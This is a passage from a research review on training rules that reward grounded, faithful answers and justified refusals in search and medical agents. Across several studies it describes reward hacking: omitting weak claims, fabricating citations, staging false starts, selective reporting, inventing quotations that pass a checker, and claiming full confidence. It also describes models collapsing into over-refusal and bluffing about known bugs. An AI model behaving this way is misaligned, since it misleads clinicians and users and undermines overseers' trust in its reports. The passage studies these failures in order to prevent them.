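| Wrong | One fails | −0.08 | −0.86 | −0.08 | −1.39 |

The gate reverses the order of the two middle rows. Without it, training mildly encourages right answers with a fabricated claim and discourages wrong answers with sound evidence. The gate makes any answer with a fabricated claim rank lowest, whether or not the answer is right, and training then slightly encourages wrong answers with sound evidence.

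By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on training such agents, treats bonuses given regardless of the answer as a loophole and advises rewarding correct formatting only when the answer is correct. Applied to grounding, that rule would withhold the faithfulness score from a wrong but grounded answer and cut its reward from 0.61 to 0.17. The worry is that an agent will collect easy points by reciting well-supported facts while neglecting the question. In medicine, there is a decent case for rewarding grounding even when the answer is wrong, since a clinician who can trust the cited evidence has some chance of noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

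Chen and colleagues also argue that the gate helps GRPO by spreading out the rewards within a group. This is doubtful, because the standard formula for the advantage divides by that spread. If all the answers in a group are right, the grounded ones have almost the same advantage whether the ungrounded ones get a reward of 0.92 or −0.08. The gate makes a real difference only in groups that mix right and wrong answers.

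The agent can also raise its reward by leaving out a poorly supported claim. If it deletes the claim that fell to 0.40, the other two average 0.925, and the reward rises from −0.08 to 1.63, slightly more than it was with three good claims. The formula doesn't reward completeness, so omitting a claim that is hard to support works as well as finding a source for it. The trained agent's high completeness score shows that it did not take this to extremes. But the threshold still gives the agent a reason to omit doubtful claims, particularly because the entailment model makes mistakes. On 200 annotated pairs, the model caught 84.2% of unsupported claims, and 12.5% of the claims it flagged were in fact supported. A single false alarm removes all the agent's credit for a right answer.

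### Which terms did the work

The team retrained the agent with parts of the reward missing. With neither the gate nor the faithfulness score, the fabrication rate was 28.5%, so rewarding relevant searches and penalizing each search did little on their own to prevent fabrication. Restoring the faithfulness score lowered the rate to 12.8%, and restoring the gate as well lowered it to 4.7%. The faithfulness score, an ordinary added term, therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement, although the gate is the distinctive part of the design.

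Removing the validity term lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Removing the penalty for searching raised fabrication only to 5.8%, which suggests that the agent was not extensively padding its claims with citations. But the fabrication rate isn't a very sensitive test of this, because it also counts a claim as supported if any one citation supports it.

One set of results is hard to reconcile with the formula. Chen and colleagues varied the weight on the faithfulness score while keeping the gate. Evidence completeness was 82.6 at a weight of 0.5 but only 65.3 at 0.1, no better than after supervised training. Yet at 0.1 the gate still withholds the full point for accuracy. In the group of four above, the right answer with a failed claim would have an advantage of −0.67, nearly as low as before. Even the agent with no gate and a weight of 0.5 scored higher than the gated agent at 0.1, with a completeness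 of 74.2. Perhaps fabrication fell at the lower weight and only coverage lagged, but the team gives no fabrication rates for these runs. At a weight of 1.0, completeness reached 86.2, but accuracy fell to 74.1% and the agent began to hedge.

The team looked for three kinds of gaming at the chosen weight and found little of any. The agent's queries were only slightly closer to its answers than after supervised training, so it was not searching for text that matched a conclusion it had already reached. Its sentences named as many specific medical terms as the outcome-only agent's (2.3 against 2.1), so its claims had not become vague. It reused slightly more of its sources' wording, but in most of the trajectories the team read, it combined several passages.

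None of these checks would catch selective reporting, which occurs in the study's showcase example, the empagliflozin question. The full agent found the trial report, which gives a 14% reduction in major cardiovascular events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths, but its summary and answer mention only the reduction in deaths. That claim is accurate and properly cited, so it passes the gate, but a clinician who read no further would miss the smaller reduction in major cardiovascular events. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that entailment checks can miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats.

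### How a composite score hid the damage

GPT-5.5 also rated each agent from 0 to 5 on five qualities, which the team averaged into a "holistic reliability score":

| Training | Correctness | Relevance | Factual support | Consistency | Avoids overclaiming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.78 | 3.55 | 3.25 | 3.42 | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Then outcome reward | 4.38 | 3.85 | 2.82 | 4.20 | 3.00 | 3.65 |
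| Then full reward | 4.35 | 4.18 | 4.55 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.38 |

A developer who watched only the average of the five qualities would have concluded that the outcome reward made the agent more reliable. Three of the qualities tend to improve when answers improve, and their combined gains outweighed the loss of factual support.

Safety ratings followed a similar pattern. On 1,000 patient consultations from HealthBench, a benchmark for medical advice, the outcome reward raised the accuracy rating by 9.5 points out of 100 but the safety rating by only 0.8, a gain that was not statistically significant. The agent trained with the full reward scored 64.5 on safety, 13.2 points above the outcome-only agent. The training questions were not open-ended consultations, so this result suggests that the habit carries over to a different task. However, GPT-5.5 graded the responses with the team's own rubric,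 so the scores are not comparable with published HealthBench results.

### Swapping the evidence

Besides grounding, Chen and colleagues tested whether the documents influenced the answers. They reran the agents on the 800 benchmark questions, replacing every search result with results for a different question. In another condition, each search returned only a notice that it had found nothing relevant.

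| Training | Normal accuracy | Irrelevant documents | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Then outcome reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Then full reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

With irrelevant documents, the full agent's accuracy fell by about 17 points and the outcome-only agent's by about 5. These drops are approximate because the "normal" column repeats the accuracies from the complete test sets, while the other two columns cover only the 800 questions. Comparing the two agents within a column avoids this problem. Given the same irrelevant documents, the outcome-only agent was 11 points more accurate than the full agent, although the two are about equally accurate in normal use.

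The outcome reward also raised accuracy more when the documents were irrelevant (8 points) than in normal use (5 points), so the agent did not need useful documents to apply what it learned from that reward. This is good evidence that the outcome-only agent answers largely from memory, and it is consistent with the high fabrication rate.

It is less clear what happened to the full agent. It may have followed the irrelevant documents to a wrong answer. Its instructions also tell it to say when evidence is insufficient, so it may have declined to commit to answers it could have given from memory. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two, though the difference would matter a lot to a clinician. Either way, dependence on evidence lowered the full agent's accuracy when searches found nothing relevant, leaving it 13 points below the outcome-only agent.

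The swap shows that the documents as a whole affect the answer, but not that the particular claims in the summary produced it. Showing that would require finer causal tests that alter one reason at a time. An agent could read a guideline, choose a drug, and then assemble three well-supported claims that played no part in the choice. That summary would receive the same reward as one that gave the agent's actual reasons, and Chen and colleagues say that their method can enforce grounding but not causal faithfulness. They also say they have not tested it on models of 70 billion parameters or more.

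### FaithMed's clinical checklist

A reward can also cover parts of medical reasoning beyond whether claims match their citations. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to write 26 yes-or-no criteria based on the stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the decision. They had a judge model score 300 example trajectories, then merged overlapping criteria, dropped those that nearly every trajectory passed or failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied. A medical expert edited the remaining 15.

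During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scores each step against the criteria relevant to it. The training code compares that score with the scores of other steps taken with similar evidence available. It then adds the resulting advantage, with a weight of 0.05, to the usual advantage for a correct answer. No gate withholds credit from a right answer whose steps score badly.

Only a few of the criteria test whether claims match their sources. Others check for visible habits, some of which would be easy to fake. To pass the check against premature conclusions, an agent must name a tempting answer, point to a clue against it, and switch to a better one. An agent can therefore pass by staging a false start, but fails if it goes straight to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that models may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. Their comparison of reasoning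 scores also leaves out the agent trained on outcomes alone, so it can't confirm or contradict the rise in fabrication that Chen and colleagues found.

FaithMed improved accuracy, whereas the gated reward hardly changed it. Averaged over seven medical benchmarks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 47.8% with FaithMed, against 41.0% with an outcome reward alone, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.2%, against 56.5%. The improvement depended on scoring each step separately. Combining the criteria into one score for the whole trajectory gave accuracies of 41.5% and 56.8%, almost the same as with no process reward.

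## FaithRL: crediting each step, and rewarding "I don't know"

MedAgent-R1's reward scored a justified refusal no higher than a wrong answer, and one bad claim counted against the whole trajectory. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards saying "I don't know" when the documents lack the answer, and adjusts the training signal separately for each sentence of the reasoning.

FaithRL's task is simpler than a search agent's. The model receives a question with a fixed set of documents, and the dataset lists the facts needed to answer it. If the documents lack any of these facts, "I don't know" is the right response. The team trained the model on MuSiQue, whose questions require linking two to four facts, and also tested it on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where they made questions unanswerable by removing documents.

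Each response has one of three outcomes. A correct response is a right answer or a justified refusal. A miss is a refusal of an answerable question. Any other wrong response counts as a hallucination.

### Aiming for exactly the required evidence

The target is a trajectory that uses all the required facts and nothing else. Gui and colleagues argue that this target avoids two extremes. If training only maximises correct responses, the model stops refusing answerable questions, because a guess might be right and a refusal gets no reward. Training that only minimises hallucinations leads the model to refuse everything, since any attempt carries some risk and a refusal carries none. Under their target, an attempt is rewarded only if the model finds and uses the evidence, and they conclude that refusals settle at a level that matches the model's ability.

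That last step has a gap, because refusing an answerable question also fails to use the required evidence and so scores zero under the target. An attempt with even a small chance of success still has a higher expected score than refusing, just as it does when training maximises correctness. Refusing can be the better choice only if a bad attempt scores below a refusal, and that difference comes from the outcome reward, not the target.

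The claim that the target also produces right answers assumes that a trajectory covering all the required evidence reaches the right answer, and that a trajectory using only required evidence does not hallucinate. The team checked both assumptions on 39,876 questions. Before training, the first held in 72.9% of the trajectories that met its condition, and the second in 89.5%. After training, the figures were 91.2% and 96.1%. The team reports that both assumptions hold more than 80% of the time, but this averages the results from before and after training. The untrained model failed to reach the right answer on more than a quarter of the questions where it had used all the required evidence.

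### The price of a wrong answer

Let $x_0$ be the share of correct responses before training and $y_0$ the share of hallucinations. The outcome reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{correct response} \\ 0 & \text{miss} \\ -x_0 & \text{hallucination} \end{cases}$$

If a question is answerable and the model's answer has probability $c$ of being right, answering earns $c\,y_0 - (1-c)\,x_0$ on average. This beats the zero for refusing only if

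$$c > \frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}$$

For the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages over the three test sets are 0.678 and 0.162, which would put the threshold at about 0.81.

The threshold is higher when the model can't tell whether the question is answerable, because a justified refusal also earns $y_0$. If the evidence is missing with probability $u$, refusing earns $u\,y_0$ on average, and $c$ cannot exceed $1-u$. With the same baselines, refusing then earns more on average than answering whenever $u$ is above about 0.16, however sure the model would otherwise be of its answer.

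The weights come from the team's main evaluation measure, the truthful helpfulness score. If a trained model has a correct share $x_1$ and a hallucination share $y_1$, its score is

$$x_1 - \frac{x_0}{y_0}\,y_1$$

The untrained model scores zero by definition, and for Qwen each hallucination cancels about 4.2 correct responses. The average reward equals this score multiplied by $y_0$, so training on the reward directly optimises the evaluation metric. Methods trained for other goals are therefore at a disadvantage in this comparison.

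The weights also make the threshold depend on how well the model performed initially. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hallucinated nearly twice as often as Qwen before training, and its threshold would be only about 0.67. Gui and colleagues present this as a strength, because a weak model first needs to learn to answer correctly. But a wrong answer harms a user just as much whichever model produced it.

### Crediting sentences

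The second part of the method acts on the advantage $A$ that GRPO gives the whole trajectory. A verifier checks whether the required evidence supports each sentence, and the training code multiplies the advantage for that sentence's tokens by

$$M = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{supported and } A>0, \text{ or unsupported and } A\le 0 \\ \alpha & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best results came with $\alpha = 0$. At this setting, training strengthens only the supported sentences in good trajectories and weakens only the unsupported ones in bad trajectories.

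In the first ferry example, the outcome reward gave runs A and B an advantage of +1 and runs C and D an advantage of −1. Under this rule, the accurate report in run A keeps its +1 and the invented date in run D keeps its −1. The invented date in run B and the accurate report in run C both get zero, so training no longer reinforces B's invention because of a lucky guess or penalizes C's accurate report because of a later mistake.

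Unlike a grounding bonus, the rule can't help when all four runs answer "the Alder", because every run then has an advantage of zero, and multiplying zero leaves it at zero.

The check also measures grounding only approximately. It counts a sentence that accurately repeats a supplied document as unsupported if the fact is not one of the required facts. The verifier also judges one sentence at a time, so it does not check whether the trajectory as a whole used every required fact.

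### Where the gain comes from

Gui and colleagues trained Qwen with each part of the method alone and with both. These are averages over the three test sets, with the answerable and unanswerable questions separated:

| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 18.7% | 32.0% | 86.3% | 0 |
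| GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 87.5% | 22.5 |
| GRPO with step rule | 71.3% | 8.4% | 20.4% | 84.3% | 27.5 |
| GRPO with new outcome reward | 68.6% | 8.8% | 22.5% | 91.1% | 43.0 |
| Both | 70.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 94.1% | 51.8 |

The outcome reward alone provides 20.5 of the 29.3 points gained over GRPO. The step rule adds 5.0 points by itself and 8.8 on top of the outcome reward. Most of the improvement therefore comes from changing the rewards for refusals and wrong answers, not from crediting individual sentences.

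Much of the gain also comes from answering less often. Compared with GRPO, the full method gave 7.6 fewer wrong answers per hundred answerable questions, but also 7.6 fewer right ones. The combined score still rises a lot because it weights hallucinations heavily. A user who prefers a guess to a refusal might not consider this an improvement. Gui and colleagues state that their method has the highest average correctness, but on Qwen plain GRPO scored slightly higher (82.8% against 82.4%), even when justified refusals count as correct.

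The exact reward weights may matter little. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination. When Gui and colleagues reran it, it scored 43.3, about the same as their outcome reward alone. The step rule does seem to help, since adding it to the outcome reward slightly raised both right answers and justified refusals. But they don't report variation between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

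The FaithRL model also did better than the GRPO model on mathematics, although this training included no mathematics for either. It solved 86.9% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, while the GRPO model solved 72.3%. Without a score for the untrained model, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from FaithRL improving mathematical performance and how much from GRPO harming it.

### The same verifier in training and measurement

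The share of supported sentences rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during FaithRL training, while GRPO and *TruthRL* produced no meaningful improvement. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged the steps during training, and the reported share comes from monitoring those training trajectories. Gui and colleagues describe no second verifier or human check, so, as with VERITAS, the rise may reflect only what the scorer accepts. Llama also wrote out the required facts as sentences and judged the final answers, though it had reference answers when judging those.

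Part of the rise may be a change of style. Under the verifier's prompt, any sentence that only states a plan or repeats something scores zero, so a model can raise its share by leaving such sentences out. The model trained with FaithRL typically finished in about three steps, while the GRPO model often took more than twice as many.

In the check of the two assumptions, however, the number of trajectories that Llama classified as strictly faithful fell from 14,355 before training to 10,208 afterwards. The discrepancy may arise because that check compared the reasoning with all the supplied documents, while the training verifier used only the required facts. Gui and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

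One of their showcase examples also contains a mistake. The question asks which song on a greatest-hits compilation by the rapper Coolio samples Stevie Wonder. The document says that the compilation's songs come from his first three albums, including *Gangsta's Paradise*. The FaithRL model misread this list of albums as a list of songs and concluded that the song "Gangsta's Paradise" was on the compilation. Its answer matched the reference, and Gui and colleagues count every step as valid. The GRPO model refused to answer because the documents did not explicitly place the song on the compilation.

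### Two other ways to score steps

FSPO, an earlier method from *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), has a harsher rule. It scores each sentence +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. It adds the average score to the outcome reward and reverses the sign of the advantage for any sentence whose score has the opposite sign. Training then makes a contradicted sentence less likely even in a good trajectory, and an entailed sentence more likely even in a bad one.

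Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, developed a separate method that is also called FaithRL, for reasoning models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. If it is right, each sentence gets +1 or −1 depending on whether the documents support it. The three rules mostly agree, except where the sentence and the answer differ in quality:

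| Sentence | Gui and colleagues | Li and Ng | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, good trajectory | Strengthened | Strengthened | Strengthened |
| Contradicted, good trajectory | No change | Weakened | Weakened |
| Supported, bad trajectory | No change | Strengthened | Weakened |
| Contradicted, bad trajectory | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |

Nie and colleagues found that rewarding every supported sentence led their policy to pad its reasoning with correct sentences that added nothing, so they subtract a penalty that grows when sentences keep closely resembling the same earlier one. To generate better examples, the training code cuts the reasoning where the verifier flags a sentence and has the model continue again from the supported part, which allows a direct comparison between the bad continuation and a fresh one. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing this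 resampling lowered the share of final answers supported by the documents from 79.8% to 67.2%, while removing the padding penalty lowered it only to 77.9%.

Unlike Gui and colleagues, they checked their results independently. An entailment model, HHEM-2.1, scored sentences in training, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, graded the results. In that grading, unsupported sentences in responses with right answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the 1.5B model, and from 8.3% to 5.4% for a 1.7B model. They also found that plain GRPO made the 1.5B model's answers better supported but its reasoning worse, a result similar to the rise in fabrication with MedAgent-R1's outcome reward.

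FSPO's results depend heavily on the test. Li and Ng report that it raised a 7B model's accuracy at recognising hallucinated answers from 48.0% to 83.0%. When Gui and colleagues reran it on their questions, 66.0% of Qwen's responses were correct, slightly fewer than with no training. Recognising a false answer is a different skill from knowing when documents are insufficient, and FSPO has no separate reward for the second.

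### When refusing or bluffing takes over

Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it abstain too often. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a separate model for each value of $\lambda$. An ideal decision-maker would follow these thresholds, but a model in training may not learn to.

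One reason, according to *KARL* (2026), is that GRPO gives every refusal a positive advantage in a group that contains only wrong answers and refusals. Such groups dominate what the model learns about abstaining, so it can settle into refusing before it has learned to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, within ten updates, a 1.5B model stopped answering questions it could still solve. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent this, because the penalty's effect also weakens as answers become rare. The paper proposes training the model to always answer and state its confidence, and applying a confidence threshold only when the model is deployed.

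Bluffing arises from the same arithmetic. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether programs were buggy. A verdict of "correct" always earned $b$, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs, while "buggy" earned $r$ only if the model gave an input that made the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, calling a buggy program correct earns more on average when $b > pr$. Across seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed.

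Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the checker rewarded only valid attempts and $p$ rose during training. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared nine such runs with nine that gave rewards at random, initially at the same average rate. Five of the checked runs avoided collapse and two were undecided, while all nine random runs collapsed. In collapsed models on the logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still tell the cases apart, so the models had kept the information but stopped reporting it. Rewarding "buggy" too highly also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

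With an abstention reward, "I don't know" is the certain payoff, and the condition becomes $\lambda < p/(1-p)$. Before training, Qwen was right in 61% of its attempts at answerable MuSiQue questions, which allows a penalty of up to about 1.6, but its baselines on that dataset give a penalty of about 3.6. By this rule, FaithRL should have led Qwen to attempt fewer of these questions, yet the share it attempted rose from 51% to 63%.

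GRPO's normalisation may be part of the explanation. In a group with one answer and three misses, the answer's advantage is +1.73 if it is right and −1.73 if it is wrong, whatever the sizes of $x_0$ and $y_0$. Che and colleagues prove that when answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1 and the threshold drops to one half, which Qwen's 61% exceeds. Bottman and Oblomkov avoided this effect by not dividing by the standard deviation. The model also became more accurate during training, and it can learn to refuse only some questions, which a single average success rate doesn't capture.

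### Without a list of required facts

FaithRL can reward justified refusals because its datasets specify which facts each question needs, a dependence Gui and colleagues acknowledge. Even then, the labels can be too strict. One question asks where Henri Christophe and other slaves held the uprising that founded a free state. With the document naming Saint-Domingue removed, the GRPO model answered "Haiti", which counted as a hallucination. The FaithRL model wrote that the uprising clearly occurred in Haiti, then refused because it lacked the exact location, and earned the full reward.

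An open-ended agent has no such list, and the documents it sees depend on its own searches. If it searches badly and then says the evidence is insufficient, this is true of what it retrieved, but a better search might have found the answer. Rewarding that refusal would also reward the bad search.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents to abstain without annotated evidence. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. With a fixed reward of only 0.05 for refusing, an agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of questions. They then made the refusal reward depend on how often an earlier version of the agent had answered each question correctly. If that success rate is $p$, the base reward for refusing is

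$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ encourages more attempts. A further correction lowers the reward when the agent refuses too often across a batch, and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and no correction, answering pays on questions that the agent gets right more than about a quarter of the time.

For an agent first fine-tuned on example searches, the adaptive reward raised precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 gave similar precision (64.9%) but only 48.8% correct overall. The adaptive reward is therefore the better choice, but it depends on how hard the question was for an earlier agent, not on what the current agent has found. An agent that retrieves the answer to a hard question and still refuses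 gets the same reward as one that searched thoroughly and found nothing.

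## EvidenceRL and SEVA: deciding whether a claim is supported

Rewarding an agent for what it has found requires a verifier that can determine whether a text supports a claim. VERITAS, MedAgent-R1 and FaithRL all depend on this check, and two projects from 2026 focus on it. EvidenceRL changes how an existing entailment model processes several sources, while SEVA trains a new verifier with reinforcement learning.

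### One source at a time

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to diagnose heart disease from intensive-care records. Each record has sections such as the physical examination, imaging reports and electrocardiogram readings, and the model may also receive three retrieved passages. The model lists five diagnoses, with a paragraph of reasoning for each. An entailment model then scores that reasoning against the evidence.

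The obvious method, joining all the evidence into one long premise and checking whether the reasoning follows from it, has two problems. First, entailment models accept only short inputs. The one Tamo and colleagues used for legal texts accepts at most 512 tokens, so most of a long premise would be cut off. Second, even when everything fits, one relevant sentence among pages of irrelevant ones may hardly affect the score, a problem they call signal dilution.

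EvidenceRL therefore pairs each section or passage with a short "anchor", which contains the patient's main complaint and recent history. For each pair $p$, the entailment model gives

$$\Delta(p) = P(\text{entailed by } p) - P(\text{contradicted by } p)$$

The value $\Delta$ is close to 1 for clear support, −1 for clear contradiction and 0 when the pair favors neither. The grounding score is the $\Delta$ with the largest magnitude, with its sign kept.

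Suppose an agent claims that the Alder entered service in 1931. The museum page supports this at 0.6, but a newspaper article contradicts it at 0.8, so $\Delta$ is +0.6 for the museum page and −0.8 for the article. The grounding score is the $\Delta$ with the larger magnitude, −0.8, so the museum page has no effect on it. Averaging the two would give −0.1, which is nearly neutral. MedAgent-R1 keeps only the highest support among a claim's citations, so the newspaper article would not affect its score.

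The verdict of −0.8 is wrong if the newspaper has a misprint, if it describes an earlier ferry with the same name, or if the entailment model misread it. In a medical record, a normal reading on Monday can seem to contradict an abnormal one on Wednesday when both are accurate. The magnitude measures how sure the entailment model is about the wording, not how reliable the source is. The rule can also overstate support. If the museum page scored 0.85, the claim would count as strongly supported even though the contradiction at 0.8 would still be unresolved.

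Adding sources makes false contradictions more likely. If one of eight texts supports a claim, and each of the other seven has an independent 5% chance of producing a stronger but mistaken contradiction, the claim fails about 30% of the time.

### A reward that puts grounding first

The full reward combines the grounding score $g$, averaged over the top three diagnoses, with scores for format and correctness:

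$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + 2\left(\frac{g+1}{2}\right)$$

$R_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely match a recorded one. A wrong answer with perfectly supported reasoning can earn a reward of 3, more than the 2 earned by a right answer with completely contradicted reasoning. In VERITAS, a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

Tamo and colleagues trained five models with GRPO on 3,700 patients and tested them on 1,000 others. The first score below is an F1 for the top three diagnoses, and the second is the share of correct diagnoses whose reasoning had a grounding score above 0.5:

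| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Supported share before | Supported share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 | 54.5 | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 53.9 | 56.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 | 46.8 | 66.0% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 | 49.3 | 56.3% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 | 54.9 | 63.1% | 69.0% |

The gain in accuracy came from the correctness reward. Without the grounding term, Llama-3.2-3B reached an F1 of 57.5, three points higher than with it. Adding the term also lowered the scores of the two smaller Gemma models by about three and five points. EvidenceRL therefore improves accuracy over an untrained model, but not over a model trained for correctness alone.

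Rewarding correctness alone also improved grounding, from an average of 45.3 to 56.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, whereas MedAgent-R1's outcome reward nearly doubled fabrication. The difference may come from the task, since a model can answer an exam question from memory but needs the record to diagnose a particular patient. EvidenceRL also doesn't require citations, so the model has none to leave out.

Reinforcement learning did not always improve grounding the most. The team also trained models on pairs of ready-made answers to prefer the better-grounded one, with no signal for correctness. With this method, Gemma-3-4B reached a supported share of 86.4%, ten percentage points above EvidenceRL, with almost the same F1 (46.3).

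To check whether the models had merely learned to satisfy the training verifier, Tamo and colleagues scored them again with a second entailment model. The supported share rose for all five models, by 1.0 to 15.5 points, compared with 5.9 to 19.5 points under the training verifier. They attribute the smaller gains to the second entailment model's lack of biomedical training. This is plausible, but the gains would also be smaller if the models had partly learned the training verifier's errors.

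The same method raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers on US bar exam questions that were supported from 32.8% to 67.6%. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error. The test set was small, and the published percentages are consistent with 117 questions rather than the stated 173. The comparison may also be unfair to the untrained model, which Tamo and colleagues describe as working without retrieval. If that was true here, the verifier compared the model's reasoning with a legal passage the model had not been given.

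### A verifier that shows its work

EvidenceRL's verifier produces a number without showing which words led to it. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter verifier to explain its judgments. Given a claim and a source, it writes out matching passages from both, a step-by-step comparison, a label and its confidence. If the claim is unsupported, it also gives one of six error types and suggests a correction.

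In one example, the claim is that 60% of participants "significantly improved", but the source reports only that 60% of subjects showed improvement. SEVA matches the percentages, finds nothing in the source to support "significantly", and labels the claim "Not Attributable" with a confidence of 0.85. It classifies the error as scope inflation and suggests deleting the word.

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 4,992 examples annotated by GPT-4o-mini, then trained it using GRPO with eight attempts per claim. With a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise, 350 training steps brought no improvement. Before this training, 28% of the model's outputs were too malformed for the program to read and scored zero. A careful comparison that ended in the wrong label also scored zero. According to the team, the model did not improve because most attempts in a group scored zero,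 so the rewards hardly varied and the advantages shrank to almost nothing.

That would be right if nearly all attempts failed, but Yuan and colleagues themselves estimate that 37% succeeded. At that rate, if attempts were independent, all eight in a group would receive the same reward in only about one group in forty. In their example, two of eight attempts are right, and they give the advantages as about ±0.04. Their formula actually gives +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The pass-or-fail run did stall, but lack of variation within groups doesn't adequately explain why.

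### What the five scores measure

The replacement reward adds five separately computed scores:

| Component | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | Valid output with all the required fields |
| Alignment | 0.30 | Each entry has a passage from the claim, one from the source (or "not found"), and a permitted status |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | Several steps, each with a permitted verdict and enough text in its fields |
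| Label | 0.15 | The label matches the reference |
| Diagnosis | 0.15 | No error type for a supported claim, or any of the six types plus a correction for an unsupported one |

Attempts with the same label can receive different rewards. A complete attempt with the wrong label receives about 0.63, one with the right label but poor reasoning receives about 0.28, and unreadable output receives zero. GRPO can therefore reinforce a well-formed attempt even when every label in the group is wrong.

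The published rules for scoring alignment and reasoning check only whether the fields are filled in, the entries come from the permitted list, and the text is long enough. Yuan and colleagues describe these scores as measures of verification quality, but no rule compares the quoted passage with the source, so the model could invent its quotations and still earn all 0.60 for alignment and reasoning. The alignment score rose from 0.917 to 0.997 in training, which means that the model filled in nearly every field, not that its alignments were correct.

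A further term adds 0.15 times the stated confidence when the label is right and subtracts 0.10 times it when the label is wrong. If the label has probability $p$ of being right, a confidence of $c$ adds $c(0.25p - 0.10)$ on average. When $p$ is above 0.4, this average is highest at full confidence, so the term encourages the model to claim certainty even when it is close to guessing.

On ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims paired with sources, training with this reward raised F1 from 64.9 to 69.0. That nearly matches GPT-4o-mini without special training (69.8) but is well below two larger verifiers that output only a label, MiniCheck-7B (81.2) and ClearCheck-8B (about 84). Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, since MiniCheck's training set was more than ten times as large. SEVA also became more likely to reject claims. It caught 74.6% of unsupported claims, up from 61.5%,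 but wrongly rejected 35.9% of supported ones, up from 31.8%. In one such error, it rejected a claim about reducing "emissions" because the source described a rule to lower "greenhouse gas output".

The main ablation varied how much of the reward went to format, alignment and reasoning together:

| Share for format, alignment and reasoning | F1 | Readable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67.2 | 100% |
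| 70% | 69.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 68.1 | 98% |
| 30% | 66.8 | 85% |
| None (pass or fail) | below 65 | about 72% |

Some reward for form clearly helped, but the differences among the first four rows are small, and the team reports no repeated runs. The team also didn't remove the components one at a time, so the table can't show whether the model needed all five components or just the format score.

The training curves suggest that format was the main obstacle. Format scores were nearly perfect after about 150 steps, so most of the later variation in reward within a group came from terms that depend on the label. The reward was then close to pass-or-fail, yet F1 kept rising until step 350.

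*ThinknCheck* (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter verifier on written reasoning. The verifier scored 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark made from eleven sets of claims that people had checked against documents. Further GRPO training with a coarse two-part reward for format and accuracy did provide a training signal, but it lowered the score to 74.2.

### Where to divide the text

Both systems depend on what counts as one claim. EvidenceRL's medical version scores a whole paragraph at once, which can give puzzling results. For one patient, a fine-tuned model cited a raised blood marker, an abnormal stress test and clots in the heart. All three appear in the published summary of the case, but the paragraph scored −0.35. An untrained model's paragraph scored +0.14, even though it described an artery as 50% blocked and the summary lists it as 80%. Scoring each fact separately would show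 which ones the verifier had rejected.

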